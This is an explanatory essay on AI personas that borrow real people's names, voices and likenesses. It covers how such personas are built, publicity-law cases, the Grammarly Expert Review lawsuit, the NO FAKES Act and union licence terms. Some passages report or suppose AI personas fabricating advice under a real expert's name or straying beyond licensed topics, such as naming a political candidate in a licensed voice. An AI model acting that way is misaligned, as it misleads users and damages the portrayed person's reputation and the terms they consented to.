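# What an AI persona owes the real person whose identity it borrows

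## Whose interests are involved when an AI speaks as someone else?

An AI persona is a character or identity that someone instructs an AI model to speak as. Many personas are invented, like a bank's help assistant with a made-up first name. Others borrow from a real person, such as a living actor's voice, a scientist's name and expertise, or a dead performer's way of playing a famous part. That person is usually absent from the conversation and may not know about it. Yet listeners take the words as that person's own, or at least as words the person would endorse.

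### How a persona is made

The personas discussed here run on a large language model, a program that companies train on enormous amounts of text until it can produce plausible text of its own. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) lists prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning as the three main tools a builder has for making the model talk like one particular person.

To prompt a model, the operator, the business that builds a product on it, places written instructions ahead of the conversation, where the user normally does not see them. The instructions supply a name, a manner, some facts and some limits. The prompt for *AI YOU Town* (2026), a research prototype for digital twins, requires the model to stay consistent with an "approved persona", to claim no identity, expertise or experience beyond what the prompt supplies, and to answer truthfully if someone asks whether it is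 an AI. Prompts can be very long. Wellyanto and colleagues describe earlier projects whose builders pasted in two hours of interview transcripts, or the raw text of a 500-question survey.

In retrieval, software searches a store of the person's writing for passages relevant to the user's latest message and gives them to the model before it answers. Wellyanto and colleagues built a clone of one of themselves this way, combining a prompt with a search over ten years of that author's private messages.

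In fine-tuning, the builder trains the model further on the person's texts, so the prompt no longer needs to describe their habits. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) cites a definition of AI clones based entirely on fine-tuning with a person's private data. The choice of method affects what the persona gets wrong. In one experiment that Wellyanto and colleagues summarise, fine-tuning was better at everyday chat style, while retrieval and memory were better at opinions and preferences. A persona can therefore get someone's tone nearly right but their views wrong.

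A voice clone or a moving face (an avatar) is then added to the language model. The language model still composes the words, and the voice clone only pronounces them. The clone is a general model of human speech, adapted to one person with a short sample of their voice. ElevenLabs, a leading supplier, asks for ten to thirty seconds of audio. Save Our Voices, a British campaign group, puts the minimum for a convincing clone at about three seconds, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026).

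Assembling all this takes no great skill. ElevenLabs' *What can I create with ElevenAgents?* says customers can pick a voice, write a first message and a system prompt, upload a "knowledge base" of documents, and choose a language model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or elsewhere. Ordinary customers can upload up to 20 megabytes, which in plain text is several million words, more than most authors publish in a lifetime. Since the parts come from different companies, the developer that trained the language model may not know whose voice will speak its output.

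An AI persona composes a new answer to whatever the user types, so nobody, including the person portrayed, can review everything it will say in advance. An actor, by contrast, could listen to a recording of their own words before anyone released it. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) made an early distinction between mimetic models and deepfakes, which tend to present behaviour that somebody fixed beforehand. It defined a mimetic model as an algorithm that learns from one individual's data and simulates how that individual would behave in new situations, as chess engines that imitate a particular player already did. A faked video of a politician contains whatever false statements its maker put there, while a persona of the same politician can produce statements on any subject, different ones for each user, for as long as the operator keeps it running.

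### Four kinds of borrowing

Sometimes a product uses only a person's voice. Michael Caine licensed his to an AI audio company, and a clone of it narrates an audiobook, as Film News reported in *Michael Caine 'narrates' audiobook with AI clone*. The clone reads the book's text, but when Meta gave its chatbot the voices of well-known actors, the chatbot also made up the lines.

Other products take a person's name and reputation but not their voice or face. In August 2025 the writing tool Grammarly launched Expert Review, which offered AI-generated editing suggestions under the names of real writers, including Stephen King, Kara Swisher and the late Carl Sagan. None of them had agreed to it, according to the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*.

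A full replica combines the person's knowledge, manner and voice. The startup Delphi sells "digital minds" of real people, including Arnold Schwarzenegger and the sex therapist Vanessa Marin. Users can type to them or call them. Video is optional. Fast Company's *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots* (2025) quotes the cofounder Dara Ladjevardian as saying, "We've centered everything around the mind."

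An AI can also speak as a fictional character whose performer is widely recognised. Netflix is using an AI-generated Gene Wilder voice for a *Wonka* reality show, according to Tom's Guide's *'Wait a minute. Strike that. Reverse it'*. Viewers can't talk to a television show, but the Darth Vader persona in the game *Fortnite* did answer players, in a version of James Earl Jones's voice. Wilder and Jones have reputations to lose, unlike the characters they played, and a character's owner may not be able to speak for the performer.

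### What counts as a digital replica

During a talk on deepfakes at Columbia Law School in October 2025, the speaker, Makena Binker Cosen, deliberately interrupted the session by answering a phone call and letting a digital replica take over. The replica had taken only days to build, with amateur knowledge and little money. *Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026), the article that followed, proposes a working definition of a digital replica as a persistent, reusable digital system, "referentially anchored to a specific, identifiable human being", that can generate "identity-signifying outputs" without that person performing at the time. Those outputs may be voice, appearance, behaviour or expressive style.

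Four features stand behind the definition:

- Referential fidelity. The system purports to stand in for a particular person. It does not have to be perfectly realistic.
- Persistence and reusability. People can store it, copy it, update it and use it again elsewhere, which separates it from a one-off deepfake.
- Separation of identity from present action. It speaks without the person speaking. An avatar that merely relays someone's live movements falls outside.
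- Recombination and automation. It applies what it has learned of the person to new prompts, including on topics the person never addressed.

Binker Cosen deliberately leaves deception off the list. New York's statute, by contrast, defines a digital replica as a simulation of someone's voice or likeness so close that a layperson could not readily tell it from the real thing. Binker Cosen accepts that this wording suits fraud and impersonation but argues that it fits poorly with openly synthetic replicas made with consent. Under the broader definition, a persona labeled "AI" still counts as a replica.

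The definition helps sort the four kinds of borrowing. Delphi's digital minds clearly meet it. So does Caine's voice clone, although the audiobook it produced is just a recording. Expert Review is a closer call because the likeness was thin, but the product purported to offer the advice of particular people, which Binker Cosen treats as what matters. The definition expressly excludes fictional characters because they have no real-world referent. Applied strictly, it therefore leaves out Wonka but covers Wilder's voice, which seems right because the performer is the one who can be hurt.

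### Who wants what

McIlroy-Young and colleagues named four roles: the target whom the model simulates, the creator who builds it, the operator who uses it, and the interactor who deals with it. In their account, the creator needs at least indirect access to data about the target. Today, the creator's work is often split between a developer that trains a general model and an operator that uses a page of instructions to give it a persona. Rights holders also belong on the list, because an estate or studio may hold the power to license an identity or character.

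Users want advice with an expert's authority, company, or a joke in a famous voice. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagined people seeking a "private audience" with a celebrity, and job applicants rehearsing with a model of their interviewer, which the interviewer might not welcome. Some users will try, for fun, to get the persona to say something the real person never would. Users also have an interest in not being fooled about who is talking.

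The operator wants customers and a persona convincing enough to keep them. It also decides, within its contracts, what the persona may talk about. These decisions can be commercial. Binker Cosen points to Synthesia, a video avatar company whose rules on legal advice, news reporting or religious practices depend partly on the customer's subscription plan. The developer sells the same model to many operators and wants it to be useful to all of them, but doesn't want to be linked to a scandal involving any one of them.

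Rights holders want to be asked and paid, and for many of them that would be enough. The Authors Guild, which condemned Grammarly's feature, also said it was excited about new income for writers from licensing their work for AI-enabled uses. A studio will care about its character, and an estate about the value of a name. These interests are distinct from those of the person portrayed, though they often align.

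The portrayed person has a financial interest too, and has more to lose. In August 2026, more than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, backed Save Our Voices in asking the British prime minister to protect people's voices by law, The News International reported. One worry is lost income. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give the example of a popular tutor whose employer uses a model of the tutor to cover a sick day, then wonders why it still needs the tutor. Most discussion of automation is about generic machines replacing generic workers, but a model of a specific person threatens someone who previously had no substitute. The other worry is that what the persona says could damage the person's reputation.

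One person can hold several of these roles. Someone who commissions a Delphi clone of themselves is the portrayed person, usually the rights holder, and something close to the operator. In *LLM Orchestration*, its slides for a Stanford lecture, Delphi promises these customers that they can view popular topics and join a conversation at any time. This is a sales pitch, but it describes abilities that most portrayed people lack.

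### Why the portrayed person is in the weakest position

Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, was one of Grammarly's experts. Grammarly had not told her, and she found out from another journalist's reporting, according to the complaint described in Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). To check whether they were included, people had to sign up, use the tool and see whether it eventually suggested them, according to Defector's *Vindicated at last in my years long loathing of Grammarly*, and the dead people on the list could not do this. The list also extended well beyond celebrities to what Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* called "more obscure academics", who are unlikely to have anyone watching out for their names.

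One suggestion under Angwin's name told the user to add an anecdote about a fictional person. A reporter can be fired for that, and Angwin called it "a deception that could end my career". In March 2026 she filed a class action against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman. Its chief executive apologised the same day and said the company would disable the feature.

Most people who talk to a persona do not know the person it portrays, so they cannot tell a faithful answer from an invented one. The portrayed person could spot a false statement at once, but never sees it because it appears in a user's private conversation. A misquoted interviewee can at least read the published article and write to the editor.

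McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that a more accurate imitation of a person could pose a greater risk to that person's reputation, even though it makes fewer mistakes. People blame a crude imitation's errors on the machine, but once an imitation has repeatedly proved right, they have reason to attribute its next odd remark to the person. This is an argument, not a measured result, and whether the overall risk grows will depend on how quickly errors become rarer as models improve. But people do sometimes attribute invented words to a real person. Obituaries of Mark Felt, the Watergate source known as Deep Throat, credited him with the line "Follow the money", which came from the screenplay of *All the President's Men*.

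A film star has agents and lawyers who can negotiate a licence before the conversation or sue after it. During the conversation, though, the star is the weakest party, with only whatever protections the others have built in. The user can object, rephrase or leave, and the operator and developer have already influenced the persona through the prompt and the training. The user's interests matter too, and sometimes they should come first, since a lonely teenager talking to the persona at night has no agent or lawyer.

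### Where the duties fall

Legal duties towards the portrayed person fall on people and companies, because a model cannot sign a licence, pay damages or appear in court as a defendant. Rothman (2026) notes in *Reframing Deepfakes* that AB 316, a California bill passed in 2025, prevents defendants in civil cases from avoiding liability by claiming that an AI tool caused the harm "autonomously". Whether a model could itself owe anyone anything is a separate, philosophical question.

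Yet companies keep or break these duties through the model's conduct. Suppose an actor licenses her voice only for cooking advice, and a user asks the persona whom to vote for. Neither the actor nor the operator's lawyers are there to step in. If the model names a candidate in her voice, the operator has exceeded the licence, even though nobody at the company chose the sentence and perhaps nobody there will ever read it.

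## What can a person legally forbid an AI persona to do?

In the United States, what a person can legally forbid an AI persona to do depends mostly on the state, because no federal statute protects people's names, faces and voices in general. According to the law firm CLL, protection against AI fakes comes from a mixture of state publicity statutes, unfair competition claims, contracts and trademark filings. Celebrities have increasingly turned to trademark law against AI imitations of their voices and images. Lionel Richie, for example, made four trademark filings in June 2026.

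### The right of publicity

A person's main legal tool is the right of publicity, the right to control the commercial use of their identity. A federal appeals court named it in 1953, in a dispute between two chewing-gum companies over pictures of baseball players.

Under California's judge-made common law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity, gained some advantage from it (commercial or otherwise), had no consent, and caused harm. California also has a narrower statute, which covers name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, and requires a knowing use in a product or in advertising. Its damages are more generous, since a successful plaintiff gets at least $750 without proving any loss, plus the profits from the use. But the loser pays the winner's legal fees, so suing would be a real risk for an obscure academic with a doubtful case.

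An operator can label its persona "AI" on every screen and still infringe, because the violation is using a person's identity without permission, whether or not anyone is deceived.

New York has no common-law right of publicity. Its statute, which dates from 1903, forbids using a person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Courts read "trade" narrowly, to leave room for news, novels and films, but they have been more flexible about what counts as a portrait. In 2018 the state's highest court accepted that a computer-generated avatar can be one, in a case where Lindsay Lohan claimed that a character in *Grand Theft Auto V* was based on her. Lohan lost because the judges thought the character looked like any woman in her twenties. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue claims under the same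 statute over AI clones of their voices.

Other states go further. Indiana also protects gestures and mannerisms, though only for people whose identity has commercial value. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice, whether real or simulated. It also applies to people who knowingly supply a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. Some states have no publicity statute. An online persona is available in every state, so a cautious operator has to plan for the strictest state's law. A portrayed person who lives in a state with weak protection may have little legal recourse.

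The First Amendment limits all these rights. California's courts ask whether a work is "transformative", meaning that its maker added enough creative expression to make it more than a likeness. In 2011 a California appeals court held that the game *Band Hero* failed this test because its avatars of the rock group No Doubt were literal recreations of the musicians doing what made them famous, performing songs on stage. The ruling seems unfavorable to most personas, since they are marketed as faithful likenesses. An operator could reply that every sentence a persona produces is new, which was not true of the avatars' performances, but those new sentences are likely to be what the portrayed person objects to.

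### Imitated voices and evoked identities

Two cases from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, extended the common-law right beyond actual names, pictures and recordings.

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, a former backup singer for Midler, and told her to sound as much like Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance" as she could. The agency had permission to use the song, and the commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture. Listeners told both Midler and Hedwig that they had thought the singer was Midler.

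The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief" but could find no law against it. The California statute did not help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. In 1988 the appeals court ruled for her under the common law, holding that when advertisers deliberately imitate the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product, they "have appropriated what is not theirs". A jury later awarded her $400,000. In 1992 the same court upheld most of a much larger award to Tom Waits, whose voice an impersonator had copied in a commercial for corn chips.

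*Midler v. Ford* makes it risky to use a soundalike of someone who has refused to lend their voice. OpenAI came close to testing this in 2024, when Scarlett Johansson, who had turned down an offer to voice ChatGPT, objected that one of its voices, "Sky", sounded very much like her. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it belonged to another actress and was never meant to resemble Johansson's. Under *Midler*, a lawsuit would probably have depended on whether OpenAI deliberately imitated her voice.

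But the decision protects only voices that are distinctive and widely known, so it doesn't help a teacher or a local newsreader. It also leaves open whether a voice clone is an imitation, like Hedwig's singing, or a use of the person's actual voice, because the builder made it from recordings of that person. If it is a use, the statute applies and fame matters less. Tennessee avoided the question by expressly protecting simulations.

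*White v. Samsung* (1992) went further. A Samsung magazine advertisement for video recorders showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, sued. The court agreed with Samsung that the robot was not her "likeness" under the statute, but said that the common law protects a person's identity however a defendant takes it. Although the wig, gown and board each meant little alone, together they identified White. A jury later awarded her $403,000.

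This reasoning suits a persona built from written instructions. An operator could leave out Stephen King's name and write a prompt for "a bestselling horror novelist from Maine" with King's catchphrases, childhood and opinions on adverbs. King owns none of these details, but users would recognize him, and under *White* he could argue that the persona used his identity.

Many people think *White* went too far, including Alex Kozinski, a judge on the same court who dissented when it refused to rehear the case. He argued that the ruling gave celebrities control over anything that brings them to mind, including parody, leaving less material for later creators. This is a strong objection in the case of AI, because a model forbidden to evoke anyone recognisable could hardly write satire, and would also have to avoid many ordinary fictional characters who remind readers of somebody.

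A person may also have a claim for false endorsement or defamation, which cover different harms. False endorsement, under the federal Lanham Act, applies when a use is likely to confuse people about whether someone sponsors or approves of a product, so here a clear label does help the operator. Defamation covers false statements of fact that damage a reputation, and a fabricated quotation can qualify. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court recognised that invented words can injure the supposed speaker, either by attributing a false claim to them or by making them look like the kind of person who would say such a thing. Public figures must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk, which is hard when a machine composed the sentence and nobody read it. Warnings can also help the operator against a defamation claim. In 2025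 a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's claim over a false accusation that ChatGPT had made up, partly because a reasonable reader would not have taken it as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and the recipient's own doubts.

### The companions in the bookkeeping app

The Beijing Internet Court dealt directly with a conversational persona in *He v. an AI technology company*. The case concerned a mobile bookkeeping app that let users create "AI companions" to chat with. Many users gave their companion the name and picture of the plaintiff, a public figure who had never agreed to this. Davidson and Ng (2026), in *Beijing Internet Court Published Model AI-related Cases*, explain that the company also recommended the virtual version of him to other users. A "training" mechanism let users shape the companion so that talking to it felt more like talking to the real man.

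The court found that the company had infringed He's rights to his name and image, as well as his general personality right, which protects a person's freedom and dignity in situations that the specific rights do not cover. The court applied this general right because the app reproduced He's personality as a whole and offered users something like a real relationship with him. American publicity law has no close equivalent. A court applying it would consider what He's identity was worth to the app, whereas the Chinese court also treated letting strangers keep a version of him as a companion as a wrong.

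The court rejected the company's defence that users had chosen He and uploaded the pictures. According to a summary that China's Supreme People's Court published in 2022, the court reasoned that the product's design and algorithms encouraged and organised the uploads, and that these uploads made the app's central feature work. The company was therefore no longer a neutral provider of technical services and was liable as a content provider.

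That reasoning depends on the company having built the slots for name and picture, supplied the training mechanism and promoted the result. A companion platform with a search page full of celebrities is much closer to those facts, whoever wrote the prompts, than a general chatbot whose user privately types "talk like He". The same court later protected a voice actor against an AI copy of her voice, in *Yin v. Company A*.

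An American platform in the same position would probably invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The law makes an exception for intellectual property claims, but the appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers a state right of publicity. The Ninth Circuit has held that it doesn't, so Section 230 still protects platforms from those claims there. The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, held in 2021 that it does, in a newsreader's suit against Facebook over the use of her photograph. A platform whose own model writes the replies may also have trouble arguing that a user posted them.

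### The experts in Grammarly

In *Angwin v. Superhuman*, the company itself chose the names used in its Expert Review product. Julia Angwin sued for herself and the other people named. Her complaint relies on the publicity laws of New York and California, under which the use of a name is enough to support a claim. A claim that depended on a copied voice or face would have failed, because Grammarly copied neither.

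Superhuman, Grammarly's owner, apologized but has rejected the legal claims as meritless. It described the suggestions as inspired by the experts' published work, and Grammarly's documentation included a disclaimer that the references to experts did not imply affiliation or endorsement.

The disclaimer would help against a claim of false endorsement. It is a much weaker defense against a publicity claim, which depends on whether the company used the names for trade without consent. Expert Review was part of a commercial product, and the names distinguished it from Grammarly's ordinary advice.

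The better defence is free speech. Anyone may write that Stephen King advises authors to cut their adverbs, and a writing tool may refer to his book. If the law required permission for that, criticism and teaching would suffer. But Expert Review also applied a named person's supposed judgment to a document the person had never seen. The suggestion it invented for Angwin, to add an anecdote about a fictional person, came from nothing she had taught. A court could protect the reference to a real book and still forbid the invented advice. That seems the sensible line to draw, though it will be hard to apply when a product mixes the two in one paragraph.

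When Angwin filed the case, it was a new test of how these statutes apply to a persona made only of a name and some text. Disabling the feature limited future harm but did not settle whether the company owes anything for the roughly seven months it ran.

### What the NO FAKES Act would forbid

A U.S. Senate bill, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would create the missing federal right. The version that the Judiciary Committee reported on 24 June 2026 would give every individual, famous or not, a property right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The right would last for a period after death, and people could license it under certain conditions but not sell it outright while alive.

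The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular individual's voice or visual likeness. It must be embodied in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person did not perform, or in a real performance that someone has fundamentally altered. A persona's spoken reply over a phone line would seem to count as a transmission. Hedwig's singing would not qualify because no computer generated it, nor would Samsung's robot, because it was not realistic enough.

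Liability comes in two forms. One is for making an unauthorised replica available to the public. The other is for distributing a product or service that makes such replicas, if it meets any of three tests:

- Its maker primarily designed it to produce unauthorised replicas of one or more "specifically identified" individuals.
- It has only limited commercially significant use apart from that.
- Its maker, or someone working with the maker, markets it for that purpose.

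Under the Senate's text, a company that supplies a product outside these three tests is not liable just because customers use it to make unauthorised replicas. That protects the developer of a general language model, and probably a supplier of general voice-cloning software. It would not protect a startup selling phone calls with an unlicensed replica of Taylor Swift. A companion platform where users build thousands of personas falls in between. It is not designed around any specific person, but it may meet the marketing test if it advertises one of its celebrities by name. The app in He's case recommended him to its users, but the American bill might still not have covered it, because an uploaded photograph is not a newly created replica and typed replies contain no voice.

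To be liable, a defendant must also know that the replica is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out. For services that host users' material, a valid notice or court order meets this requirement. If the persona of the actor who licensed her voice only for cooking advice names a political candidate, the operator has arguably used her voice without authority, but nobody at the company knows. Under the bill, an operator that does not count as an online service also escapes liability if it removes the material as soon as practicable after learning of it. The actor would therefore have to discover the remark before the law could help her much.

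The remedies also seem designed for films and songs. An individual who infringes would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company generally $25,000. An online service that makes no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Plaintiffs could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits, if these came to more. A song is clearly a work, but the bill leaves unclear how many works a persona produces in a week of phone calls. After a notice, some platforms would also have to block later uploads that match the "digital fingerprint" of the removed file. This works against copies of a video but is little use against a persona that says something different each time, so the person portrayed would need to challenge the product itself.

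On labels, the bill is strict. A disclaimer that a replica is unauthorised, or that AI generated it, is no defence. There are, however, several exclusions:

- News, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant.
- Documentary, historical or biographical portrayals, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression of an authentic recording.
- Genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody "consistent with the public interest".
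- Fleeting or negligible uses.
- Advertisements for any of these works, where the replica is relevant to them.

These exclusions do not apply to sexually explicit depictions. The committee's amended text also excuses a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who is not publicly recognised or whose voice or likeness has no commercial value.

The definition leaves out names, writing style, opinions and expertise, so the bill doesn't cover a text-only persona, however closely it imitates someone or however much damage it does. It would not have covered Expert Review. If somebody built an unauthorised copy of a therapist that gave dangerous advice, she could use the federal right against a version that used her voice, but not against a text version that gave the same advice word for word. The sponsors were aiming at deepfakes, for which voice and face are the right things to protect. That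 limit makes less sense for conversational personas, because the harm often lies in what the persona says.

State law would have to fill the gap, and much of it would remain in force. The bill overrides state claims about digital replicas in expressive works but preserves those that existed on 2 January 2025. *Midler*, *White* and the ELVIS Act all predate that. The bill would also count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, so platforms could not use that section's immunity against the new federal claim.

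### Why the bill has not passed

The bill's opponents mostly worry about speech. *Tell Congress*, from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the bill would create a property right in someone's "look, voice, and general style" broad enough to cover parody, news and criticism. Including style is an overstatement, since it is not in the bill's definition. The group has a stronger objection that the bill creates a property right where the real harm is to privacy. People can license property away, and a right designed for licensing suits performers with something to sell better than it suits a private person who wants to be left alone.

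The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the exclusions cover important kinds of speech but objects that they form a closed list. Copyright's fair use doctrine lets a judge protect a use that nobody foresaw. Under a closed list, a new kind of expression would have to fit one of the existing categories or rely on the First Amendment directly. Conversational personas illustrate the difficulty. A satirical video is finished before anyone sees it, so a judge can decide whether it is satire. A satirical chatbot of a senator may give a user a joke in one reply and serious but wrong information about taxes in the next.

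FIRE, a free-speech organisation, made a more general argument against an earlier version of the bill, arguing that the law can already punish AI-generated expression that amounts to fraud or defamation, and that a broad property right goes beyond that. But neither fraud nor defamation law covers someone whose voice is used in a harmless product without her consent, which is the case the bill's supporters care about.

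In Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), the technology industry group NetChoice predicts that platforms will remove lawful material to avoid penalties, and it calls the procedure for contesting a removal unworkable. The Senate's text gives that complaint some support, because a user who wants material restored must provide a notarised signature and a statement under penalty of perjury, then wait at least 14 days. Platforms also risk almost nothing by removing lawful material, but they risk a large penalty if they leave unlawful material up. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice faces a penalty of at least $25,000, which should discourage some abuse.

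The sponsors reply that they have already addressed these concerns. The law firm Manatt, in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, lists the contest procedure and wider First Amendment protections among the changes in the 2026 version. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat and the lead sponsor, called the bill a "real compromise", Roll Call reported. YouTube and TikTok support it, as does the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which gathered more than 16,000 signatures. The bill's exclusion for satire answers the crudest version of the objection, that it would ban jokes about politicians, but doesn't address the point about platforms, which will often decide in a hurry and without a judge.

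On 18 June 2026 the committee approved the bill by voice vote. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), described the vote as unanimous. Four senators, including Ted Cruz, nonetheless raised concerns, mostly about speech.

By then, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, the Trump administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing NO FAKES along with a children's online safety bill and age verification. No agreement followed, and on 30 September Blackburn, a Republican and the bill's other main champion, tried to pass NO FAKES on its own by unanimous consent. This procedure skips a formal vote, but any senator can stop it by objecting.

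Cruz objected, questioning whether the law might cover satire from *The Onion* or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn answered that the bill did not threaten free speech and was a tool against scams that would be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz had voted for it in committee and told Blackburn he was happy to work with her, so his objection may reflect their long quarrel over AI regulation as well as First Amendment concerns. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

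### Denmark and the European Union

The Danish government proposed a similar right in 2025, as an amendment to the country's copyright law. The draft would let anyone, famous or not, object when someone publicly shares a realistic digital imitation of their appearance, voice or other personal characteristics without consent. Parody, satire and social criticism would stay lawful, except for some seriously harmful disinformation. The amendment was to take effect on 31 March 2026. Like the American bill, it focuses on realistic imitation, so a persona that borrows only a name and a way of thinking would be hard to challenge under it.

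Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Those who use AI to make deepfakes, which the Act defines to include images, audio and video, must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for evidently artistic or satirical work. The disclosure rule for published text covers only material meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

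These are duties to the listener. An operator could comply by announcing at the start of every call that the voice is artificial, without asking the person whose voice it is. The announcement helps the portrayed person, since fewer callers will mistake the persona for them, but the AI Act gives them no right to refuse the use of their voice. They would have to rely on data protection law or on the personality rights of individual member states, which vary much as American publicity law does.

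## What do voice and likeness licences promise, and have the promises been kept?

The man in the Beijing bookkeeping app and the writers in Grammarly never agreed to the use of their identities. A performer who signs a licence is better placed, because a contract can settle matters that publicity law doesn't cover, such as which subjects a persona avoids. Celebrities and companies nearly always keep their licences confidential, so the best public evidence of what a licence can contain comes from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which publishes many of the terms it negotiates. These are minimum terms, and a star with a good agent can ask for more.

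### What the clauses cover

Every licence has to say which uses it permits, and advertising contracts define those uses very narrowly. Under the commercials contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) agreed with American advertisers, an advertiser that has an actor perform a second script must pay for a second commercial. It can change the opening or ending to suit another product of the same brand, but only one of the same type, such as tooth powder instead of toothpaste, but not shampoo. The contract also bars advertisers from using "digital doubles" to evade its terms. For a digital replica, the producer needs "clear and conspicuous" consent based on a description of the intended use, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The performer gives this consent in a standard rider or another signed document.

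The union's video game agreement, which members ratified in July 2025, generally ties consent to one game. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that, for most uses, an employer cannot get consent for future games when it first hires the performer. A performer who wants the job would find it hardest to refuse at that point.

Outside union agreements, people can grant far broader rights. In January 2026, the TikTok star Khaby Lame sold his company in a deal worth about $975 million, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Digital Twins and the Right of Publicity*. The buyer acquired the right to build an AI twin from Lame's face, voice and mannerisms. The twin can give new performances in several languages at any hour.

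A licence can also exclude subjects. Under the game agreement, the employer must tell performers the genre, the size of the role, and whether the content is sexual or violent or includes slurs before they consent, so they can turn the job down, as Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* reports. This works when the employer's writers decide what the character says, but someone talking to a live persona can bring up anything, so a persona licence also needs a list of subjects that the persona must decline, whoever raises them.

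Payment in games usually depends on how much the replica says. SAG-AFTRA's March 2025 chart of bargaining positions (SAG-AFTRA, 2025) lists a rate that both sides accepted, one minimum fee for every 300 lines, with a line averaging ten words. Those 3,000 words take about twenty minutes to speak at an ordinary pace. A talkative character with live dialogue could say that much to every player, and the union had pointed out that such a character "could say 100 lines or a million lines". The agreement therefore prices live dialogue separately, at a minimum of 7.5 times the union's basic rate, GamesBeat reported.

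Permission to clone a voice is different from permission to train a general speech model on it. SAG-AFTRA (2024) drew this distinction when it explained its agreement with the voice company Ethovox. The general model behind a voice clone, which the union calls a "foundational voice model", learns from a large volume of anonymised recordings, and nobody's voice is recognisable in its output. The Ethovox agreement requires consent and payment even for that model. Performers need a contract to secure these terms because the right of publicity protects a recognisable identity, so it offers little protection to someone whose voice has been blended with thousands of others.

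Sublicensing clauses determine whether the company holding the licence can pass the voice on. A persona may involve a voice supplier, an operator and the operator's business customers, and the performer may have dealt only with the supplier. According to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025), the game agreement lets a producer obtain certain replicas from an outside licensing platform without fresh consent from the performer, as long as the performer authorised the platform. Any limits the performer wants therefore have to be in their agreement with the platform.

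Finally, performers need a way to find out what a licensee has done. Game companies must report within 90 days of release which characters used a replica and how they calculated the pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. In a bulletin on its contract for independent games, SAG-AFTRA adds that employers must cooperate when the union asks how they have used a replica. These clauses help settle disputes about money, but a company could file an accurate report without telling the performer what the character had said to players.

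### Why nobody can approve a conversation in advance

Approving each use works well in audio advertising, because a thirty-second advertisement contains perhaps 75 words, which do not change after the performer has approved them. Narrativ is an online marketplace where brands make audio ads with AI voices. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, says its agreement with Narrativ combines the ordinary contract for audio commercials with an addendum on replicas. When a brand sends a performer an offer, it must identify what it is advertising, and SAG-AFTRA tells members that they will have "oversight over every single use" of their replica in a commercial. ElevenLabs runs a similar marketplace for famous voices, including Michael Caine's, where companies apply to use a voice and the rights holder decides.

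A live persona has no script to send an actor for approval, and a caller will wait only a second or two for a reply. There would also be too many replies for an actor to review. About 700 million people a month were using Meta's AI assistant by 2025, according to company figures in heise online's *Meta AI*. If one in a thousand of them chose Judi Dench's voice and heard ten replies a month, Dench would have seven million replies to approve each month. At ten seconds each, they would take more than two years of nonstop listening.

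The union accepted this in the game negotiations. In its March 2025 chart, it described live dialogue, which it calls "real-time generation", as basically a chatbot, and conceded that it is "impossible to know in advance what will be spoken in your voice". So it bargained instead for a specific disclosure that the replica would speak live, a higher fee, and consent that would lapse after five years unless the performer renewed it. Employers wanted consent with no end date.

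The final agreement includes the disclosure and a higher fee, but in one respect it gives performers less control over live dialogue than over other uses. Performers can normally suspend their consent during a strike, but not once an employer has built their replica into a game for real-time speech, according to Slator. These performers also cannot check beforehand what the replica will say.

The performer can still approve parts of a persona before launch by listening to the clone, reading the written limits and reviewing a batch of test conversations. An operator could even restrict the persona to answers that the performer has approved word for word. That would restore the performer's full control, but the result would be more like a searchable set of recordings than a conversation, and most operators would not pay a star's fee for it.

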